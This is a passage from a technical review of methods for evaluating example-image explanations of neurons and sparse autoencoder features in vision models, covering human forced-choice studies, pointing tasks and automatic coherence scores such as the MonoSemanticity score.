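where $m$ is the number of images that the metric actually uses. Accuracy uses all of them, recall only the active ones, precision only the marked ones, and IoU those that are active or marked.

In the example with 10 active and 20 marked images, $m$ is 20 for IoU, and the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the measured 0.5 is within 0.30 of the true value. For accuracy, $m$ is 10,000 and the margin is 0.014. Accuracy is the most stable metric here but one of the least useful, because it is close to 1 for almost any explanation of a neuron that rarely activates. Narrowing the IoU margin to 0.05 would take about 740 active or marked images, which would require a collection of roughly 370,000. These margins are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller.

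The margin grows when a researcher tries several explanations and keeps the best, because one of them may have scored well by chance. Yan and colleagues account for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With six similarity rules, this widens the margin from 0.30 to 0.37.

### Direct tests with example sets

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both sanity checks only with labels for text concepts. The calculation for rare neurons holds for any yes-or-no vector, including one derived from images. The metrics may rank the same way for graded similarity values, but this is an inference, and no one seems to have run the checks on concept vectors made from example images.

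Studies of image models often use text even when they could avoid it. In their automatic test of an image model's features, Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions of image patches, such as "a close-up of a blue and white sky", each with an activation on a scale of up to 10. The language model used these to write an explanation, then served as the simulator that applied it.

The closest direct test uses passages of text as the examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, studied sparse autoencoder features of a small language model without writing any descriptions. They embedded a set of passages $E^+$ that activate the feature and a set $E^-$ that don't. They then scored a new passage by its average similarity to the two sets,

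$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+}\cos(q, e) \;-\; \frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{e \in E^-}\cos(q, e),$$

where $q$ and $e$ are embeddings. This is nearly the same rule as subtracting the similarity to the least activating images from the similarity to the most activating ones. The AUC was mostly close to 0.5, and only examples from the top tenth of the feature's activations reached 0.64 to 0.70.

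This is a poor result, because AUC is lenient towards overly general explanations. Paulo and Belrose blame the embedding model, which is small and represents the whole passage, whereas the feature often responds to a single word in it. Whole photographs pose a similar problem when a neuron responds to a small detail, though cropping can reduce it. The scores also correlated only moderately (0.48) with how well people could pick out a non-activating passage from among activating ones. A large language model doing the same task reached 0.84, so the examples contained information that the similarity rule did not capture.

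*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests explanations made of images, for sparse autoencoder features of vision models. A model receives the images that activate a feature most, with the active patches highlighted, and predicts which of two test images activates the feature more. Other versions add the least activating images, or reconstructions in which the feature is stronger or weaker. The evaluation covers 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder, with five pairs of test images per feature. The score is the share of correct choices, which is closely related to AUC. An explanation could therefore score high even if its examples also fit many images on which a rare feature is inactive.

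## Tests with people

Example images are supposed to help people predict what a neuron does, so the most direct evaluation is to show people the images and test their predictions. Most studies use a forced-choice test, in which participants see nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and pick the one that activates the neuron strongly. The neuron's score is the share of correct answers over many trials, and guessing gives 50%.

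### The participant as the similarity rule

The participant supplies the similarity rule by judging, however vaguely, how well any new image fits the strongly activating set. In each trial, they pick the image that fits better and guess if both fit equally well. The share of correct answers is therefore the AUC of the concept vector in the participant's head, computed over the images used in the pairs, so Oikarinen and colleagues classify the test as an approximate measurement of AUC. It is approximate because people are inconsistent and because the pairs usually come from the two extremes of the neuron's range, which makes the images easier to tell apart than an arbitrary active image and an arbitrary inactive one.

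AUC and the share of correct answers barely fall when a concept is too broad. For example, a neuron might be active only on the 10 flamingos in a collection of 10,000 photographs that also contains 600 other birds. A participant who concludes from the examples that the neuron responds to birds has to guess only when the weakly activating image shows another bird. If the inactive images are chosen at random, this happens in about 6% of trials. The participant guesses right in half of those, and so scores 97%. But the participant would accept all 610 birds as matches, and the neuron is active on only 10 of them, which gives an IoU of 0.016. Pairing each flamingo with another bird, such as a heron, would expose the mistake. The standard test doesn't do this, because it selects the weakly activating image by its activation alone.

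### Photographs against feature visualizations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They asked whether feature visualizations help people predict activations, and used real photographs as a simple baseline. Their first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels of InceptionV1. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and varied how many reference images participants saw.

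| Reference images | Photographs | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Participants did better with the baseline photographs in every version of the experiment. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any reference images they did little better than chance, so the reference images must have supplied most of the information. Experts did no better than laypeople. Results did not differ significantly between channels chosen at random and channels the researchers picked because they looked easy to interpret.

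One could object that the example photographs have an unfair advantage because the two test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that feature visualizations should be able to do well here, since their advocates value them for being free of the coincidences in real photographs. This reply is convincing if the aim is to fill in a concept vector for a collection of photographs. However, they tested only one way of generating the synthetic images, and another might do better.

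The increase from 73% with one reference image to 91% with eighteen supports showing both more examples and weakly activating ones. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

### Covering part of an image

A person can pick the right photograph without knowing what in it activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, and someone who concludes that it responds to dogs will still choose correctly. Feature visualizations are supposed to avoid this problem, because the optimizer includes only what raises the activation.

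Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One square was placed where covering the image lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the neuron more. The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, and each of five groups of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference image.

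Participants with feature visualizations were right 67% of the time. Those with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch did equally well, at 66% to 67%. Participants with no reference images were right 60% of the time, which is well above chance because common sense helps. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains more visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose covered region had less contrast.

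Nine reference images therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with no images, and to only about four points above a rule that ignores the neuron. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. The task has a built-in limit, since a large square may cover more or less than the feature that matters. Participants also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people who can recognize images that strongly activate a neuron also know what in those images it responds to.

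### Nine networks and 767 neurons

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the forced-choice test to ask whether larger and more accurate networks have neurons that are easier to understand. They tested 767 neurons in nine networks, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed the quality checks.

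With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on all nine networks. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every network for which the researchers made them. The researchers left out the transformers because they knew of no sound method for generating visualizations for them. A ResNet-50 hardened against adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that fool a network) had more helpful visualizations than the ordinary version, but photographs were still better.

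Scores vary widely between neurons in the same network. Each neuron received 30 answers, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to compare networks by their averages, but it leaves considerable doubt about whether any one example set works. Collecting 30 answers for each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, which is why researchers are interested in automatic measures that could replace the participants.

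### Less extreme test images

Zimmermann and colleagues first made the test as easy as possible by taking both test images from the extremes of the neuron's range. For two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with captions, they repeated the test with images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the neuron's activations. The reference images stayed the same.

Participants did much worse when the test images came from the 99th percentile, and worse still at lower percentiles. With feature visualizations, their scores fell close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers didn't test feature visualizations at the lower percentiles because scores had already been fairly low on the easy test. Neurons with high scores on the easy test could still show a large drop on the harder ones.

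The researchers call the first step a small increase in difficulty, but it is a large drop in rank. The test images came from the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. In the easy test, the strongly activating image ranked just behind the references, within about the top 200. At the 99th percentile it ranks around 12,800th, at the 95th around 64,000th, and at the 85th around 192,000th. An ImageNet class has only about 1,280 training images, so if a neuron responds only to flamingos, the images around the 99th percentile no longer show flamingos.

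For such a neuron, even a correct explanation wouldn't help participants pass the harder test. Someone who knows that the neuron detects flamingos can only guess when choosing between two images without flamingos. A low score at the 99th percentile therefore shows that the examples contain little information about the neuron's weaker responses, which make up almost all of the activation vector. It doesn't prove that the participants misread the examples.

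How much this matters depends on whether the weaker responses have any effect, and Oikarinen and Weng's measurements suggest that they do. The examples may still accurately show what the neuron detects when it is most active, but that would not explain its whole function.

Zimmermann and colleagues consider another defense of the examples, that the neuron might have two separate modes of behavior, with the harder test drawing its images from one and the references showing the other. They reject this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But the content a neuron responds to can change even when the distribution is smooth. Neuron 136 in Oikarinen and Weng's study responded to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dogs further down, and such responses could overlap into one smooth curve. A test that reveals this kind of change is fair if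 the examples are meant to explain the neuron's behavior over its whole range.

### Neurons against dictionary features

Another possible reason for low scores is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. If a neuron's top images mix apples with sports scenes, participants can't find a common pattern. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, collecting 16,835 responses from 481 participants. They compared neurons with features from a dictionary, which is a set of directions in activation space whose weighted sums approximate a layer's activations.

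They built their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorization. Let $A$ be a table with one row of activations per image. The method looks for two smaller tables, $Z$ and $D$, such that

$$A \approx Z D^\top,$$

with no negative entries in either. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and the matching column of $Z$ says how strongly that direction is present in each image. A sparse autoencoder does a similar job. The researchers preferred the factorization because it is more stable and because activations after ReLU are never negative, so a direction with negative entries would point to places that the layer can't reach.

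Researchers took the 300 images that most activated each of 80 neurons in a ResNet-50 and 80 in a VGG16, and learned ten directions per neuron from the layer's activations on those images. For each neuron, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. One group of participants took the forced-choice test with the original neurons, and another took it with the directions. The test was consistently easier with the directions, and their advantage grew in deeper layers.

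The comparison also changed which network looked more interpretable. The ResNet-50 came out ahead of the VGG16 only when participants saw dictionary features. To find out why, Colin and colleagues measured how far each direction $d$ spreads over the layer's $p$ neurons, using

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries and $\|d\|_2$ is the length of the vector. With four neurons, $(1,0,0,0)$ gives 1 because the direction coincides with a single neuron, $(1,1,0,0)$ gives 0.59, and $(1,1,1,1)$ gives 0. The ResNet-50's directions were more spread out, so its neurons tended to take part in several features at once, and a test of single neurons underrated the network.

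*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* describes a separate user study with a different set of directions. It compared single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. People again found the single neurons less interpretable.

These results are weaker evidence about how well example images explain a given neuron. The chosen direction represents the most common pattern among the neuron's top images, and the other nine directions are not tested. A neuron that responds to apples and sports might get a direction for apples, which participants would recognize easily, but the sports scenes would still need an explanation. Colin and colleagues state that they measure visual coherence, meaning whether people can recognize a common pattern and find it again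 in new images. Coherence does improve, but partly because the examples have to explain only one of the neuron's patterns.

### Answering by elimination

Colin and colleagues had also noticed a semantic confound in the standard test and added a control to reduce it. Two years later, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do without useful examples. In one trial from the earlier study of nine networks, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn, but it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. A participant can therefore rule out a new picture of corn and choose the other image without understanding the neuron.

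In the control, images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, replaced the nine strongly activating images. These should reveal almost nothing about what activates the neuron, but the weakly activating images stayed on the screen. If the test measured only how well people understand the strongly activating examples, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50, in 2,480 trials with 62 participants, and 53.6% on a transformer called ViT-B/32, in 1,840 trials with 46 participants. Both results are significantly above chance.

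Elimination may also explain some of the correct choices in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers looked through the trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and they couldn't say how.

Raw scores can't be compared directly between networks because the baselines differ. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which puts the ViT-B/32 ahead, with 26 or 27 percentage points (depending on rounding) compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

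Whether the reversal is real depends on the correction. A participant who can already answer 60% of the trials without the strongly activating images has only 40% left to gain. The usual correction for guessing takes this into account. If $a$ is the accuracy with proper examples and $b$ the baseline, the share of the remaining trials that the examples solve is

$$u = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives nearly the same score for both models, 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the ViT-B/32. The experiment is good evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the transformer is more interpretable.

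Whether elimination is a flaw is also debatable. If the explanation consists of both sets of images, people can legitimately learn from the weakly activating ones. For a neuron that certain features suppress, these images may even reveal as much as the strongly activating ones. But the control shows that a forced-choice score depends on both sets, so it doesn't measure how well people understand the strongly activating images alone.

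### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong image. They applied both tasks to sparse autoencoder features from the final layer of six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for general use. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

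The researchers chose comparable features by taking 559 photographs covering ImageNet's broader categories and finding the three features that mattered most for each network's prediction on each photograph. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

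In the first task, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. Let $v$ be the heatmap's value at that place and $p$ the share of pixels with a value no higher than $v$. A click on the hottest pixel has $p = 1$. Let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

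Suppose a feature responds to a dog's nose, and 80% of the pixels are cooler than average, so $p_\mu = 0.8$. A click near the nose with $p = 0.95$ scores 0.875, and a click on the lawn with $p = 0.4$ scores 0.25. A pixel of exactly average heat scores 0.5.

Someone who clicks at random doesn't generally score 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Random clicks make $p$ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$. This is 0.5 if half of the pixels are below average, but only 0.35 for the nose. The actual chance level is therefore lower for features with small, concentrated heatmaps.

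In the second task, participants describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers cut a patch from each of the nine photographs where the feature is most active and use CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between the description and each patch. The average is the description's plausibility score. Unrelated pairs score about 0.19. A second measure, agreement, is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

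After quality checks, 13,400 responses from 377 participants remained. The table gives the median for each network, except for confidence, which is an average. Localizability is the score $s$ multiplied by 100.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
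| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two networks trained with labels did best on the first three measures, though ViT-S was barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 in localizability. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst and agreed on least, so confidence is evidently a poor measure of how well people understand a set of example images.

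A heatmap is an estimate of where a feature is active, so the researchers scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from another method. All the scores fell, by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first and SigLIP came last, but ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's lead over the four foundation models of the same size therefore seems better supported than a general advantage for networks trained on labels. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report the same general advantage in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, but they belong to the same group and use the same kind of pointing task, so the confirmation is hardly independent.

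The new tasks can also miss when an example set gives people too broad an idea of the feature. Participants have to click somewhere in each photograph and are never asked whether the feature is active in it. Someone who mistakes a flamingo feature for a bird feature will click on the flamingo and get full marks. The descriptions don't reveal the mistake either, because CLIP compares them only with patches that activate the feature, and several people can agree on the same overly broad description. Removing the weakly activating image stops participants from answering by elimination, but that image was the only part of the forced-choice test that could catch this mistake.

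The scores are also more reliable for whole networks than for single features. In a pilot study with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that testing more neurons improved the reliability of the network's average more than collecting more answers per neuron did. In the main study they therefore spread about 1,700 pointing trials per network over 545 to 1,305 features. A typical feature got between one and three answers, too few to judge its example set.

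### Focal features

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that might explain why some networks did better. The strongest candidate was locality, which is how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. They measured it by applying the formula for $H$ to heatmaps, with pixels in place of neurons, so that 1 means all the heat is on one pixel and 0 means it is spread evenly. Networks whose features had higher locality scored higher on localizability (a correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

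A plausible reason is that a focal heatmap shows the viewer which part of each example to look at. If the heat covers most of the photograph, the viewer has to guess whether the animal, the grass or the whole scene matters. The scoring formula probably didn't create the link with localizability, since random clicks score lower on focal features. DINOv3 also fits the pattern. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's.

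Each of these correlations is based on six data points, one per network. For a correlation of 0.91 among six points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.99. The researchers also examined around thirty correlations between their three measures and properties of the networks, so one or two could be significant by chance. The six networks differ in their training data, training methods and many other ways, any of which might explain the correlations.

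The same weakness affects the paper's claim that interpretability is unrelated to performance. ImageNet accuracy correlated at −0.48 with localizability, and performance at dividing images into labeled regions correlated at −0.77 with plausibility. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with six networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. The data are compatible with no relationship and also with a considerable trade-off.

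Some evidence from single neurons counts against locality. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether neurons with a clearly localized peak of activation were easier for participants and found no reliable relationship. They used a different task and looked at ordinary neurons, many of them polysemantic, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. The new study covers nearly 5,900 features, and comparing focal with diffuse features within the same network would be a much stronger test than comparing six averages.

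## Automatic measures based on image similarity

To cover every neuron in a network, researchers have written programs that score example sets by comparing images. Some take the forced-choice test in place of a human participant. Others measure coherence, meaning how similar a neuron's strongly activating images are to each other, and don't test any prediction. Researchers call both kinds of score measures of interpretability, but they can give very different results.

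### Simulated participants

Klindt and colleagues used a program based on LPIPS to imitate participants. They decided not to score each neuron by the program's accuracy (the share of trials in which it picks the more strongly activating image) because the accuracy was often at its maximum, which made it hard to tell neurons apart.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced LPIPS with DreamSim and the right-or-wrong outcome with a probability. They call the resulting measure the machine interpretability score. DreamSim passes each image through several pretrained vision networks and compares the outputs by cosine similarity.

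For a new image $q$, the program computes $\Delta(q)$ by taking the average similarity of $q$ to the strongly activating examples and subtracting its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, much as Paulo and Belrose did for text.

Each trial has one strongly activating new image $q^+$ and one weakly activating new image $q^-$. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}},$$

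and the neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

Suppose a neuron responds to flamingos. A new flamingo photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, so $\Delta = 0.4$. A photograph of a truck has an average similarity of 0.25 to both sets, so $\Delta = 0$. The formula uses a constant $\alpha$ to convert $\Delta$ into a probability. The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$, but with cosine similarities the printed formula could then never exceed 0.65, even though some groups of neurons average 0.99. The program presumably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying, which gives the flamingo photograph a probability of 0.92.

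The values $\Delta(q)$ form a concept vector, so the machine interpretability score is a smoothed AUC of that vector, computed on images from the two ends of the neuron's activation range. Like AUC, it penalizes overly broad explanations only lightly. The program can also choose the correct image by elimination, because resemblance to the weakly activating examples counts against an image.

### Agreement with people

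Zimmermann and colleagues used the 767 neurons that people had already rated in the 2023 forced-choice study as the benchmark. They used 5% of these neurons to set $\alpha$, the only parameter they fitted to the ratings. Across neurons, the program's scores correlated with people's at 0.80. The human scores were noisy because each neuron had only about 30 answers, and they estimated that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82.

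The correlation between averages for whole networks was 0.98. It was calculated from 14 points because two of the nine networks appear in several test conditions. These conditions probably include the harder tests with less extreme images. If so, part of the correlation arises because scores fall when the test gets harder.

Better evidence comes from a test on neurons that people had not yet rated. Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score all such neurons in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. Then 236 new participants took the forced-choice test. The program's scores averaged 0.99 for the high-scoring neurons, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low-scoring ones in the two networks. People's scores were close to these values, and their scores for randomly chosen neurons fell in between. The correlation of 0.85 in this experiment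 probably overstates how well the program ranks ordinary neurons, because the researchers picked the extremes. But researchers can clearly use the score to find neurons whose examples will help people with this task and neurons whose examples won't.

### Results for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 image classifiers. They estimate that using human raters would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores range only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. Most of the difference between networks comes from their worst neurons, since the best neurons score about 0.95 in every network. The networks with the widest spread of scores have a separate group of neurons just above 0.5, whose examples are almost useless for the task.

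More accurate networks tend to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within a single training run, a ResNet-50's score also reached about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the score was above chance because the neurons' responses depended strongly on color, so a neuron can be fairly predictable without having learned anything.

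DreamSim might also miss what the examples of a complex neuron have in common, which would lower the scores of more accurate networks even if people could see the pattern. The human data cover only nine networks, so they can't rule this out for the other 826. Many of the 835 networks are probably also closely related, which makes the correlation less certain than it would be with 835 independent networks.

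Wider layers also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers. But that correlation is based on the averages of five groups of layers, and wider layers may differ in other ways, such as depth. In a smaller exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a layer's own neurons and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This is surprising because sparse autoencoder features have much higher coherence scores than neurons.

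### Measuring coherence alone

Klindt and colleagues chose a coherence score, the average similarity across all pairs of a neuron's top five images. They used it to compare the neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 with directions found by clustering the layer's activations. The directions had more coherent top images than either the neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The human data support this result only indirectly, because Klindt and colleagues had used them to check whether LPIPS could stand in for participants in the forced-choice test.

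A fixed number of top images suits some neurons better than others. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore use a whole collection of images and give more weight to those that activate the neuron more. They rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, the MonoSemanticity score is

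$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose three images activate a neuron, two of koalas and one of a teddy bear, with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. All other images have an activation of 0, so every pair that includes one of them has a weight of 0.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First koala, second koala | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
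| First koala, teddy bear | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Second koala, teddy bear | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.7 | | 0.95 |

The score is $0.95 / 1.7 = 0.56$. Without weights, the average similarity would be 0.47. (The paper's preprint divides by the number of pairs in the collection instead of by the total weight. In a collection of 50,000 images, this neuron would then score practically 0.)

To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs and took the majority. The majority chose the neuron with the higher score in 82.8% of cases (79.0% in the preprint). Agreement rose from 57% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

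The overall figure gives equal weight to all differences in score between 0 and 0.9. But the features of a typical sparse autoencoder in the study had an average score of about 0.2 and a standard deviation slightly below that, so two randomly chosen features would differ by only about 0.2. For pairs with differences between 0.1 and 0.3, agreement was 66% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score reliably separates very coherent features from very mixed ones, but it is much less reliable for comparing two ordinary features of the same autoencoder.

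### Why sparse features score so high

In every layer of the CLIP model that Pach and colleagues examined, all the neurons score 0.01, while the best features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers score between 0.57 and 1.00. The neurons are unlikely to all have equally incoherent top images. Their scores are probably low because their activations spread around a middle value, so almost every image keeps a substantial weight after rescaling. The top 16 images out of 50,000 then have little effect on the score, which is close to the average similarity of two random images. Such a neuron could score 0.01 even if its top 16 images all showed koalas.

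A sparse autoencoder feature is 0 for most images, so its score depends on the few that activate it. This may explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no advantage for sparse autoencoders, since their score uses only images from the ends of the activation range. In the 2023 data, they also found no meaningful relationship between how rarely an ordinary neuron activates and how well people did with its examples. But the studies used different networks and autoencoders, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to sparsity alone.

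Making the autoencoder sparser raises the MonoSemanticity score further, but the features together capture less of what the layer represents. When Pach and colleagues allowed one active feature per image instead of 50, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.37, while the share of the layer's variation that the autoencoder could reproduce fell from 75% to 31%.

### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

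SemanticLens embeds every neuron's set of example images, and Dreyer and colleagues use these embeddings to compute three measures. Clarity measures how similar a neuron's examples are to each other, polysemanticity measures whether they show several distinct things, and redundancy measures whether different neurons represent the same thing.

Simple versions of all three need only the embeddings. For clarity, one can take the average cosine similarity between every two examples. If the $m$ embeddings have length 1 and their average is $\vartheta_k$, this equals

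$$\frac{m\|\vartheta_k\|^2 - 1}{m - 1},$$

so it takes no pairwise comparisons. The four example photographs of the neuron for apples and sports, at 0, 10, 80 and 90 degrees, have $\|\vartheta_k\|^2 = 0.58$ and a clarity of 0.44.

To check for polysemanticity, one can divide the examples into two groups and compare their averages. In this example, each group has a clarity of 0.98, but the cosine similarity between the group averages is only 0.17. This indicates two distinct meanings. The clarity of 0.44 alone would not show this, because a neuron whose examples are all loosely related could have the same clarity. To measure redundancy, one can find each neuron's most similar neighbor in the same layer and average these similarities.

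Such measures describe only the images in the example set, so unlike the MonoSemanticity score, they don't change if the neuron also responds somewhat less strongly to thousands of other images.

### Encoders that make everything look similar

Any score that uses embeddings depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, focus on anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's embeddings to point in similar directions whatever the images show. In their collection of photographs, pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 with DINOv3. When they computed MonoSemanticity scores with each encoder, CLIP gave the highest and DINOv3 the lowest, regardless of which network the autoencoder came from.

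The same effect appears in the preprint by Pach and colleagues. The CLIP neurons average 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. For the features of one sparse autoencoder, the average rises from 0.23 to 0.62. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but near the bottom with the smaller CLIP model.

Much of this inflation is easy to remove. If $\mu$ is the average similarity of two random images, the corrected score

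$$\frac{MS - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

is 0 for a random collection and 1 for identical images. Using the original neurons' averages as estimates of $\mu$, the autoencoder's two scores become 0.22 and 0.27. The encoders also matched people's choices about equally well in the user study, so CLIP's inflated values did not spoil the order of the neurons.

The criticism therefore applies mainly to comparisons between scores from different encoders. Filus and Pokuciński make such comparisons themselves when they use each network as the encoder for its own autoencoder. Using one encoder for all networks, as Pach and colleagues do in their main results, avoids the problem. The choice of encoder still affects which images count as similar, and subtracting a constant can't correct that.

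### A coherence score without an encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects in terms of their shared and distinctive features. They replace the embedding of image $n$ with $B_n$, the set of autoencoder features that are active on it. A feature counts as active if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one:

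$$T(n,m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}.$$

A feature's score is the average of $T$ over pairs of images that activate it, estimated from up to 1,000 random pairs. Suppose a koala feature is active on three images. The first image also activates features for fur, trees and gray, the second activates features for fur and trees, and the third activates features for sofas and toys. The first two images share three of four features, so $T = 0.75$. The other two pairs share only the koala feature and have $T$ values of 0.17 and 0.20, so the koala feature's score is 0.37.

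The reasoning is that a feature for one concept will usually occur with similar sets of other features. A feature for birds' wings, for instance, often occurs with features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature should occur with a wider variety of features.

Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on 18 sparse autoencoders for each of three networks. With DINOv3, the encoder least affected by anisotropy, the score's correlation with the MonoSemanticity score was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 autoencoders. With CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Features with higher scores also activated on images whose embeddings varied less.

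They also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing features. They trained a linear classifier to recognize 100 classes from an autoencoder's features, removed the features that mattered most for one class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The table shows how strongly this drop correlated with each autoencoder's average score. Each cell lists the correlation for the new score first, then the one for the MonoSemanticity score.

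| Network | 1 feature removed | 4 features removed | 32 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.16 / 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.58 |

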